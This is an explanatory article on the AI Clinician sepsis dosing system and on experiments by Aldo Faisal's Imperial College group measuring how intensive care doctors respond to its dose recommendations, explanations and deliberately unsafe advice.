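# Aldo Faisal's studies of how intensive care doctors respond to AI recommendations and explanations

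## The AI Clinician and why its makers began testing doctors, 2018 to 2022

The AI Clinician is a computer system that suggests doses of two treatments for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Aldo Faisal, who holds posts in bioengineering and computing at Imperial College London, developed it with Anthony Gordon, a professor in the college's department of surgery and cancer, and Matthieu Komorowski, a clinician whose doctorate in AI they supervised. The group published the system in 2018 and has since run experiments on what doctors do with such advice. Myura Nagendran and Paul Festor, both of Imperial's doctoral training centre in AI for healthcare, are first authors on the resulting papers.

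### Why nobody agrees on the dose

Sepsis affects up to 50 million people worldwide, and a fifth of them die, according to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In bad cases, blood pressure falls so far that the organs don't get enough blood and oxygen. Doctors respond with fluid, usually a salt solution through a drip, and in more severe cases with a vasopressor (usually noradrenaline), a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either treatment leaves the organs undersupplied. But excess fluid builds up in the body and is a known risk factor for organ failure, and too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

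Guidelines recommend keeping mean arterial pressure (roughly, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) at 65 millimetres of mercury or more, but they do not specify what to give a particular patient. According to Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, decades of research have left open how much fluid a patient needs, who needs a vasopressor and when to start it, how to balance the two, and even which measurements to aim at. Randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between different blood pressure targets. Treatments that improve short-term measurements such as blood pressure or urine output can worsen survival, so a doctor cannot rely on those measurements alone to guide treatment.

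This makes sepsis dosing an awkward subject for research on AI advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that most medical studies of AI advice involve diagnosis, where researchers can score doctors against a known right answer. In sepsis dosing, a doctor who overrules the computer may be right, but outside the extremes nobody can say for certain.

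### How the AI Clinician works

The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The group could not let the program experiment on patients, so they trained it on records of what doctors had already done.

The records came from MIMIC-III, an anonymised public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and covered 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis. For each admission, the researchers took up to 72 hours of data on 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs received, and divided it into four-hour blocks. When a block contained several readings of the same variable, they averaged them, as with heart rate, or added them up, as with urine output. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 groups with similar readings. Each group is a "state",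 and a patient's stay is represented as a sequence of states.

The group simplified treatment in the same way, dividing fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, with the lowest level meaning none, which gives 25 combinations. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients had moved to each of the other states and turned the counts into probabilities. They threw out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program could choose only among doses that doctors had given reasonably often. Only the final outcome affected the score, which added 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and subtracted 100 if the patient had died.

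With these pieces the program can calculate what any dosing rule is worth. The value V of a state s is

V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) Σₛ′ T(s′,s,a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where π is the dosing rule, a is a dose combination, T is the probability of moving from s to the next state s′, R is the reward on arrival, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Put in words, a state is worth the average of what may come next. The program starts with a random rule, works out the value of every state under it, switches each state to the dose with the best expected result, and repeats until no switch helps. What comes out is in effect a lookup table with 750 rows. For a new patient the system finds the state whose typical readings lie closest to the patient's own and reads off the suggested dose of each drug.

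### The 2018 claim and the dispute over it

In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, which reported a test of the AI on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of the AI's dosing at 84.5 and the doctors' actual dosing at 56.9. The AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients had been on a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have been on one 30% of the time under its advice. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to have given doses close to the AI's suggestions.

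Imperial's publicity made stronger claims. In its announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Kate Wighton wrote that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98 per cent of the time, a figure that does not appear in the paper's main text. The announcement also quoted Faisal as saying that the system had seen nearly 100,000 patients and learned from each case, but about 79,000 of those patients were in the test set, which was not used for learning.

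The weak point is the method of estimating the value of a dosing rule that nobody has followed. The group used weighted importance sampling, which reuses the historical patients but weights each one by how well the doses they received fit the AI's rule. At each step, the weight is multiplied by the probability that the AI would pick the dose given, divided by the probability that doctors would. For this calculation, the group assumed that the AI picks its preferred dose 99% of the time and one of the other 24 doses the remaining 1%. If doctors give a certain dose half the time in some state and it is also the AI's preferred dose, the weight of a patient who received it roughly doubles. If the AI's preferred dose is a different one and the 1% is spread evenly, the weight shrinks to less than a thousandth of its previous value, so a patient whose doses differ from the AI's preferred ones at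 a few steps contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the 2018 study, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored better than the doctors did. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test" and blamed the weighting, which in their view kept very sick patients who die despite good care from counting in the AI's score. They also objected to summarising patient data in four-hour blocks. A vasopressor acts almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can fall sharply and recover within a single block. The summary would then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and a program might learn from this to give the drug to people who do not need it. When they rebuilt the method with 5,366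 patients and one-hour blocks, they found a patient whose pressure stayed below 65 for hours while their version recommended no treatment.

Komorowski, Gordon, Faisal and their co-authors replied in March 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and that they had never presented it as one. They had a good answer to the no-drug result, pointing out that the weighting discards every patient who received a drug, so the estimate for that policy rests only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the same effect could not explain the AI's own score, since the AI recommends more vasopressor than doctors do. They dismissed the untreated patient as a single cherry-picked case from a different model, which seems fair. They conceded that the four-hour time step was "quite coarse".

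I find the more important concession elsewhere in the reply.

They wrote that "little inference can be drawn" about which dose was right when the AI and the doctors chose differently. Yet the AI's advice could change treatment only in those cases, and they were not rare. The reply reports that more than 5% of patients had received the suggested dose in 513 of the 750 states, so in the other 237 doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time.

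Later work on other models gives the critics some support. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that models trained on fixed time blocks adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular intervals, and that the usual tests on past records cannot detect this weakness. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a newer dosing model scored 2.97 points above clinicians overall but 1.43 points below them in complex cases, where the viable treatments varied most. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop from the other cases was statistically significant.

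### Four hazards

The 2018 paper evaluated whether the AI's doses were good on average, but gave little information about how often they might be dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied this question with safety engineers from the University of York in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Since nobody could define the right dose, they had expert clinicians define four that were plainly wrong, then counted how often doctors and the AI chose them across 984,269 data points from the Boston records.

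| Hazardous choice | Patient's condition | Data points with that condition | Clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Low arterial pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
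| Highest fluid dose | Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

By the paper's totals, clinicians made these choices 21,489 times and the original AI Clinician 20,079 times, about 6% less often. (The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, and overlap between the hazards can explain only a small part of the gap.) The AI did better on three hazards. For withholding fluid, the difference was not statistically significant.

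The group then changed the reward. Besides the 100 points for survival or death, the program now lost 30 points for every hazardous choice, a penalty the group chose by trial and error. A patient who survived after four such choices would score below zero. The retrained system made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians. Its estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, and part of that drop came from the harsher scoring.

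The comparison does not show how many mistakes doctors made, because some will have had good reasons for their choices that the database does not record. Festor and colleagues admit that the data probably still included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had deliberately left untreated. The study also did not examine whether patients fared worse after a hazardous choice. The retrained AI still recommended a hazardous dose at about one data point in 52, and someone would have to catch those recommendations.

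### The doctor's reaction

The group designed the AI Clinician as decision support, meaning that it suggests a course of action and a doctor decides. The patient's treatment therefore depends on what the doctor prescribes after seeing the suggestion. The work up to this point could not measure this, because the doctors in the records had never seen any advice from the AI. Doctors might ignore a safe suggestion or reject an unsafe one, so the safety of the suggestions alone does not determine their effect on patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which took the AI Clinician as the basis for its own research with clinicians, likewise notes that recommendations have an impact only if someone implements them. Festor and colleagues ended their study by calling for bedside practitioners to appraise the tool.

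The obvious worry is over-reliance, where doctors follow AI advice they should have rejected. It stems from automation bias, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) define in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* as a tendency to disregard contradictory information, or not to look for it, once a computer has offered a solution. This bias can be severe. In an experiment they cite with 50 general practitioners, only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

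Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help, because a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation can in theory spot a bad reason and reject the dose. In these papers, an explanation is information shown with a recommendation to say why the system made it, and an AI that supplies one is "explainable AI", or XAI. The only explanation in the 2018 paper was a ranking of variables by their importance across all patients. Jeter and colleagues complained that doctors could learn nothing from this about an individual dose, and the AI Clinician group agreed in its reply that the ranking did not make the system interpretable for a single patient.

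Faisal's laboratory had developed a way to measure how much AI advice changes a person's answers, in a study outside medicine. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) asked 167 people online to predict school pupils' grades, showed them an AI's prediction, and let them answer again. They measured the AI's influence by the shift between the two answers rather than by asking people how much they trusted it. A good AI made people's second answers significantly more accurate, but a poor one did not.

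For doses, the group's later simulation papers use a version that they credit to Yaniv, who studied how people take advice:

influence score = (final dose − first dose) / (AI dose − first dose)

If a doctor first prescribes noradrenaline at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, sees the AI suggest 0.40 and settles on 0.25, the dose has moved 0.05 of a possible 0.20. This gives a score of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it gives 1, and moving away from it gives a negative score. If the AI suggests exactly the dose the doctor first prescribed, there is no score because the formula would divide by zero.

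The score does not measure whether the advice was good. It measures what share of the distance to the advice the doctor moved, so the same score means a larger change in dose when the advice is more extreme. Had the AI in the example suggested 1.00 instead of 0.40, a score of 0.25 would have meant a final dose of 0.40, twice the doctor's original choice.

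## The vignette experiment: 86 doctors prescribe with AI advice and explanations, 2022 to 2023

Faisal's laboratory tested explanations on the general public before testing them on doctors. In the grade-prediction study, Shafti and colleagues gave some participants a chart with each AI prediction, showing which facts about the pupil had raised or lowered the predicted grade the most. Other participants got no explanation. A "good" explanation was the chart from the AI in use, whether that AI was good or poor, and a "poor" explanation was the chart from the other AI. Everyone began with 30 practice rounds, learning the right answer after each guess, so that they could judge how reliable their AI was.

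The study's discussion of the explanations contradicts its statistics. In the discussion, Shafti and colleagues write that people moved further in response to the good AI when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor, as if simply having one reassured them. The later paper on doctors repeats this. But in the results, people with the good AI moved further with no explanation than with a good one (p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in 20). With the poor AI, a good explanation made no significant difference compared with none, and a poor explanation reduced the shift. *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022), which first presented the doctors' results, described the laboratory's work with non-experts as showing no substantial effect of explanations, which is closer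 to the statistics.

The results on accuracy are clearer. People with the good AI made smaller errors when they saw a good explanation than when they saw a poor one or none, even though they changed their grades less than people who saw no explanation.

### The design

The experiment used vignettes, which are on-screen cases that take the place of real patients. Nagendran and colleagues recruited a convenience sample, meaning doctors they could easily reach, of 86 intensive care doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior) with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor spent about 45 minutes on 16 cases, laid out much like the electronic records in British intensive care units, and chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. The first four cases were for practice and were the same for everyone.

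The 24 patients came from the Boston records used to train the AI Clinician. The researchers picked 12 so that the AI's doses would agree with usual practice on both drugs, one or neither. They chose the other 12, who were less sick, to represent typical patients in the database.

Every doctor worked under four conditions, or arms, with different patients in each. In the baseline arm they saw only the patient's data. The peer arm added a plot of the doses doctors in Boston had given to patients in the same clinical state. In the AI arm they saw the two doses the AI Clinician actually recommended, and in the explanation arm they saw those doses with a list of five patient variables.

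For each patient, half the doctors were in one arm and half in another. Each doctor gave only one answer per patient, so the researchers measured the effect of advice by comparing different doctors on the same case. Unlike Shafti's participants, the doctors did not give an answer before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate an influence score for the vignettes.

The researchers listed the five variables on which the patient's values were closest to the average for the patient's group, one of the AI Clinician's 750 states. They reasoned that the AI's dose applies best to a patient who is typical of the group.

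A patient's heart rate might almost match the group average while their blood lactate, which can rise when tissues are short of oxygen, is far above it. Heart rate would then rank high and lactate low, even if lactate is what worries the doctor. The list explains why the patient was put in the group, but not why the dose was recommended. The same five variables would appear even if the group's recommended dose were dangerous. Several doctors commented afterwards that the variables did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons.

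### What the doctors prescribed

The main result is the average gap between the doses in each arm and the baseline doses for the same patients.

| Information added | Fluid, ml/h | p-value against baseline | Vasopressor, mcg/kg/min | p-value against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' past doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

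An extra 90 ml an hour adds up to more than two litres over a day. The vasopressor shift is a tenth of the researchers' threshold for a large dose. Adding the explanation made almost no difference to the dose of either drug. Doctors took an average of 83 seconds per case with the explanation, 79 with the AI dose alone and 83 at baseline, and these differences were not significant.

Nagendran and colleagues used absolute differences, so a dose 50 ml above baseline and one 50 ml below it both count as a shift of 50. The table gives the size of the change but not its direction. Because absolute differences cannot cancel out, even two groups of doctors looking at identical screens would show some gap, since doctors disagree. The peer arm had a gap of 70 ml an hour and was statistically indistinguishable from baseline. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the AI's advice added 90 ml an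 hour to the disagreement already there.

The researchers did not adjust the p-values for the number of tests they ran, and the table alone contains six. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.008. Both AI results for fluid fall below this threshold, as does the vasopressor result for the AI dose with an explanation, but the vasopressor result for the AI dose alone does not. The 2022 abstract, based on 85 doctors, reported a significant effect of AI advice on fluid and none on vasopressor. The evidence that the AI influenced prescribing is therefore stronger for fluid than for vasopressor.

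The experiment cannot establish that doctors listen to an AI more than to their colleagues, because it showed peers' doses as a distribution and the AI's advice as a single number. A doctor can copy a single number, but a spread of past doses may contain the dose the doctor already had in mind. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the doses also differed between the two arms, and they report no direct test of one arm against the other. A fair comparison would show everyone the same dose and change only the label. Gaube and colleagues varied the label in an X-ray study that the paper cites, and found that experts were more confident in their answers, but no more accurate, when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI.

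Advice of any kind also changed how much the doctors' prescriptions varied. They varied more when the recommended dose was above the baseline average and less when it was below. One possible reason is that doses cannot go below zero, which leaves less room for disagreement among low doses. A hospital that introduced such a system to make treatment more uniform could make it less uniform for some patients.

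None of this shows that the doctors relied too much on the AI. The right dose was not known, so a doctor who moved towards the AI's dose may have improved the treatment or made it worse.

### Who followed the advice

Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors' attitudes to AI or years of experience predicted how closely they followed its advice, and found very little link. Doctors with a more positive attitude to AI, measured by four questions beforehand, prescribed slightly closer to its doses, but the correlations were tiny (−0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for vasopressor) and not significant. Years of experience had no link with fluid doses. For vasopressor, more experienced doctors stayed slightly closer to the AI, with a correlation of −0.086. The researchers call this non-significant, although its p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold. Either way, a correlation of that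 size accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

The study measured how far the doctor's dose was from the AI's, so a doctor who would have prescribed the AI's dose anyway was counted as following its advice perfectly. The weak correlations are therefore poor evidence that experience doesn't protect doctors against bad advice.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation had so little effect. The AI's dose alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. The explanation may have been too basic to persuade them. Doctors may also have formed a habit of using or ignoring it early in the series of cases. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it tested only one simple kind of explanation.

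### Two experiments on explanations from 2026

More recent experiments have used explanations written by language models, in diagnostic tasks where researchers know the right answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, including its mistakes. The first of these saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, the second a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and the third a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

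Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those given the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those given the list. All three differences were significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists with the list adopted its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. They adopted the wrong diagnosis much less often with the step-by-step argument (30.4%), but the rate was almost the same with the plain diagnosis (30.6%), which gave almost no reasoning. The step-by-step figure also comes from only four cases.

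Part of the benefit of the step-by-step argument may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when asked for a plain diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step argument. They note that this removes the cases where AI support mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness did find a benefit. The advantage may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

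In the other experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues compared doctors with the public. It had nearly 800 participants, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that members of the public judged whether a mole was cancerous, while primary care doctors had the harder job of listing the skin diseases that might explain an image. They saw an AI prediction alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or a language model's written reasoning.

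DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written reasoning made the public more dependent on the AI. With the reasoning, their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 21.1% when it was wrong. A wrong prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6%. Doctors' accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong. Overall, it improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with written reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning also made doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

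Adding an explanation to a bare recommendation produced no clear gain in the skin study or the AI Clinician vignettes, unlike in the radiology study, although the skin study measured accuracy and the vignettes measured only changes in dose. The radiologists may have benefited because they could check a written argument against the scan, which a list of five variables does not allow. But the doctors in the skin study also had written reasoning to check, so this cannot fully account for the difference. They were generalists looking at skin disease, whereas the radiologists were working in their own specialty.

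Experience mattered more clearly in the skin study than in the vignette experiment. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than practising doctors, and Zewe reports that the people who deferred most were those who performed worst without AI. Similarly, Shafti and colleagues had found that people whose first guesses were further off shifted more. Nagendran and colleagues could not test for this pattern because they had no correct dose against which to score a doctor's skill.

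Even experienced doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, especially if it came with written reasoning, according to Columbia DBMI. In the AI Clinician vignettes, doctors saw the AI's dose without first having to commit to their own, which may have increased the influence the experiment was meant to measure.

### Why usefulness ratings are a poor guide

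After the vignettes, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Trainees gave them an average of 2.22 and consultants 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the AI when it came with an explanation, and Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

Much of the case for medical explanations rests on such reports. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that measured whether clinicians could understand an AI's output, and 25 reported a benefit, often based on ratings. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm. In one study the review describes, clinicians often misjudged their own understanding. Sepsis research has also relied on ratings. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a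 study in which clinicians rated treatment advice as more useful when it came with an explanation based on patient variables.

The vignettes are weaker evidence against doctors' usefulness ratings than Nagendran and colleagues suggest. The researchers compared how useful doctors found an explanation with how close their doses were to the AI's, but an explanation can be useful because it exposes a bad recommendation. A doctor who rejected the AI's dose for that reason could rate the explanation 5 for usefulness, and that response would count as evidence that ratings don't match behaviour.

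The radiology study avoids this problem because its cases have right answers. Spitzer and colleagues found that the groups rated the AI's help about equally, even though the group shown the list followed wrong advice far more often than the others. Each radiologist saw only one format and so could not compare them, which may explain some of the similarity. But if a hospital had chosen a format by asking its doctors how helpful each one was, it would have had little warning about the list.

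Ratings are better suited to finding out whether doctors want a system. The doctors in the vignette experiment had just changed their prescriptions in response to an AI, but when they were asked how likely they were to use one for sepsis prescriptions, trainees averaged 2.55 out of 5 and consultants 2.16.

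## The simulation study: 38 doctors face safe and unsafe AI advice, 2022 to 2025

Faisal's group next tested whether doctors would catch a dangerous AI recommendation. The vignettes could not test this because nobody knew which of the AI Clinician's doses were dangerous, so the researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves and made a third of it unsafe. They brought 38 intensive care doctors into a simulated ward at Imperial and recorded what each one prescribed before and after seeing the advice.

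Several publications describe this experiment. The earliest is the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician demonstrator project report* (2022), from a programme that helped to fund the work. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, gave full details of the patients. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where the doctors looked, and Festor and colleagues published the main safety results in 2025. All report on the same 38 doctors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

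### One trial

One of the six simulated patients was a 33-year-old woman whose heart valves were infected and leaking badly. Doctors entering the room found a mannequin with a pulse and breath sounds, a monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a nurse, played by a researcher who gave only standard answers. The patient was feverish and breathless, with fluid collecting in her lungs, and was already on noradrenaline at 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her blood pressure was 103/38, a mean of about 60. The guideline target is 65, so a doctor who considered only her blood pressure might have raised the dose.

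After examining her, the doctor prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, rated their confidence, and said whether they wanted to escalate, meaning to ask for a senior doctor's opinion (or a second opinion, if already senior). A large screen then showed the AI's doses with four explanations. In the safe version, the AI suggested slightly less noradrenaline than she was getting. In the unsafe version, it suggested nearly 12 times as much, along with a lot of fluid. That much noradrenaline would have narrowed her blood vessels so much that her heart would have struggled to pump blood forward through its leaking valves, and more fluid would have backed up into her lungs.

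The doctor said how far they agreed with the advice and again answered the questions about doses, confidence and help. The last question, on which the study's main result is based, was whether the doctor would stop the AI's dose if it were about to be given automatically. The researchers had explained that stopping a dose was different from disagreeing with it, since a doctor may dislike a dose without thinking it dangerous.

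The preprint lists the doses for all six patients, with fluid in ml an hour and noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| Patient | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 50, pneumonia, little fluid so far | Fluid 900, no noradrenaline | Fluid 40, no noradrenaline |
| Woman, 84, urinary infection | Fluid 70, noradrenaline 0.09 | Fluid 5, noradrenaline 0.75 |
| Woman, 42, new infection after eight days in intensive care | Fluid 50, noradrenaline 0.04 | Fluid 100, noradrenaline 0.54 |
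| Man, 63, perforated bowel, on noradrenaline at 0.34 | Fluid 236, noradrenaline 0.38 | Fluid 20, no noradrenaline |
| Woman, 33, infected heart valves | Fluid 30, noradrenaline 0.02 | Fluid 278, noradrenaline 0.47 |
| Man, 29, flesh-eating infection, on noradrenaline at 0.14 | No fluid, noradrenaline 0.19 | Fluid 377, noradrenaline 0.02 |

Each doctor saw all six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe. The first case always had safe advice, to build some trust in the AI, and which patients came with unsafe advice varied between doctors. When the researchers tested the cases on doctors from Imperial's critical care research group, they agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

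The participants learned only afterwards that the advice was invented. In the briefing, the researchers told them that the AI had done well on past records but nobody had yet tested it on current patients. The registration, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, states that the briefing would deliberately not mention the AI Clinician. The results therefore concern what doctors do with bad advice, not how often the AI Clinician gives it.

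### How many unsafe doses got through

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The 2022 report gives 81.6% for the unsafe ones, a difference of one trial. The gap between safe and unsafe is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the doctors could clearly tell the two kinds of advice apart. But they were also fairly ready to stop advice that the researchers considered safe, which made up about 44 of the roughly 107 recommendations they stopped.

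The abstract of the 2025 paper has a more striking comparison, but it counts rejections differently for safe and unsafe advice. It reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. The 92% includes cases where the doctor would have let the AI's dose go ahead but asked for another opinion, while the 29% includes only cases where the doctor would have stopped the AI. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so counting those requests too would have put the figure for safe advice between 36% and 65%, depending on how often the same doctor both stopped the AI and asked for help.

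The 92% is a share of unsafe recommendations, not a share of doctors. Doctors neither stopped nor escalated six of the 76. Each doctor faced two, so between three and six doctors missed at least one, and between 84% and 92% of doctors caught both.

Junior and senior doctors stopped unsafe recommendations at similar rates. Juniors, defined as doctors with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% and seniors 83%. Festor and colleagues call this a non-significant trend, with a p-value of 0.11, but even "trend" seems too strong. Their percentages imply 17 juniors and 21 seniors, and with those numbers the test they describe gives a p-value of about 0.66.

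Juniors asked for help 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. If these requests count as catches, juniors caught 94% of the unsafe doses and seniors caught 91%, though this difference could also be due to chance. Juniors let two unsafe doses through, and seniors let through four.

The experiment had no senior doctor to answer requests for help, so it could not test whether escalating would have stopped the unsafe doses. Festor and colleagues assume that a second opinion would most likely have led to rejection. That is plausible for doses this extreme, although the senior doctors who took part missed some of them too. Doctors asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, and in 57% after unsafe advice. The increase was significant, so bad advice prompted some requests. But some of the escalations in the 92% total probably came from doctors who were unsure about the patient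 from the start and had not noticed anything wrong with the AI's dose.

Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a handful of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician. Doctors expected to look for a colleague's confirmation when the AI's advice differed from their own view. One junior doctor brought up night shifts, when the full team is not there to ask.

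### Rejected advice still moved doses

Doctors changed at least one of their two doses in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. Fluid doses shifted by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted more after unsafe advice, by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues refer to the "reduced influence" of unsafe recommendations, which fits the fluid figures but not the vasopressor ones.

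The influence score, the share of the distance to the AI's dose that a doctor covers, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The vasopressor shift could still differ eightfold because the unsafe doses were much further from the doctors' initial doses. Among the doctors with eye-tracking data, final vasopressor doses were on average 0.04 from the safe advice and 0.30 from the unsafe advice. If the average shifts were towards the advice, doctors had covered 0.01 of a distance of 0.05 in the safe cases and 0.08 of 0.38 in the unsafe ones, or about a fifth each time. This estimate is rough because the shifts come from all 38 doctors and the remaining distances from only half of them.

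Suppose a doctor first prescribes noradrenaline at 0.10 for the 84-year-old woman with the urinary infection, and the AI then suggests 0.75. The doctor thinks this is dangerous and says they would stop it, but decides the patient may need a bit more than they first thought and raises the dose to 0.23, a fifth of the way to the AI's suggestion. The study would record a successful stop, even though the patient would get more than twice the doctor's original dose.

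I think this matters more than the stopping rate for a system that only gives advice, because the patient would get the doctor's second prescription whether or not the doctor says they would stop the AI. It is unknown whether the shifts would have harmed anyone. Some doctors might also have changed their minds on a second look without any advice, and the experiment had no trials in which they prescribed twice without it.

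Festor and colleagues offer some reassurance. In the cases where unsafe advice clearly shifted vasopressor doses, such as that of the 84-year-old, the effect was no longer apparent among doctors who had not asked for help. The doctors whose doses shifted most may have been the ones who wanted a senior to check their decision. But excluding everyone who asked for help also shrinks the sample, which makes any effect harder to detect.

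### The nurse's arguments

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. If the doctor had decided to stop it, the nurse pointed out that the AI had seen thousands more patients than they had, asked what the point of new technology was if nobody used it, and asked where they would stand legally if they went against it and something went wrong. If the doctor had let the dose through, the nurse argued for stopping the AI, asking for instance whether it had ever seen a patient like this one.

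Thirty-six of the 38 doctors did not change their decision when the nurse challenged it. The other two, both juniors, switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it. The abstract says doctors were persuaded to change their dose 5% of the time, but the nurse challenged the decision to stop the AI.

Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's benefits and limits, and on the legal position, could have prevented the two reversals. They do not comment on the other half of the script, in which the nurse warned against the AI's advice. The only two changes were towards accepting the AI's dose, so the warnings did not persuade any doctor who had accepted an unsafe dose to reject it. There can't have been many such doctors, and a real nurse could have given reasons specific to the patient, which would probably be more persuasive than a general doubt about computers.

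### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for only 19 of the 38. Festor and colleagues found no evidence that this loss biased the sample, but that seems inconsistent with their own figures. Only six of the 21 seniors had usable data, compared with 13 of the 17 juniors, so the eye-tracking results mostly describe junior doctors.

The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes hold still on one spot, as a sign of attention. After the advice appeared, doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin when the advice was unsafe. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that doctors made no visible attempt to "debug" the bad advice by going back to the patient's data.

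It may also mean that the doctors didn't need to check the chart again. They had examined the patient a few minutes earlier, and someone who has just read that a woman with leaking heart valves is on 0.04 of noradrenaline can see that 0.47 is wrong. They might well have gone back to the chart if the error had been subtler.

People tend to blink less when they concentrate. Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors blinked 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, chart and monitor, and about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's advice and explanations. The doctors may have looked at the AI screen without giving it their closest attention, though part of the difference could come from the effort of reading a dense paper chart.

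### Did the explanations help?

The vignette experiment had tested one basic explanation. This time the doctors saw four at once, modelled on types that the group had used with reinforcement learning systems:

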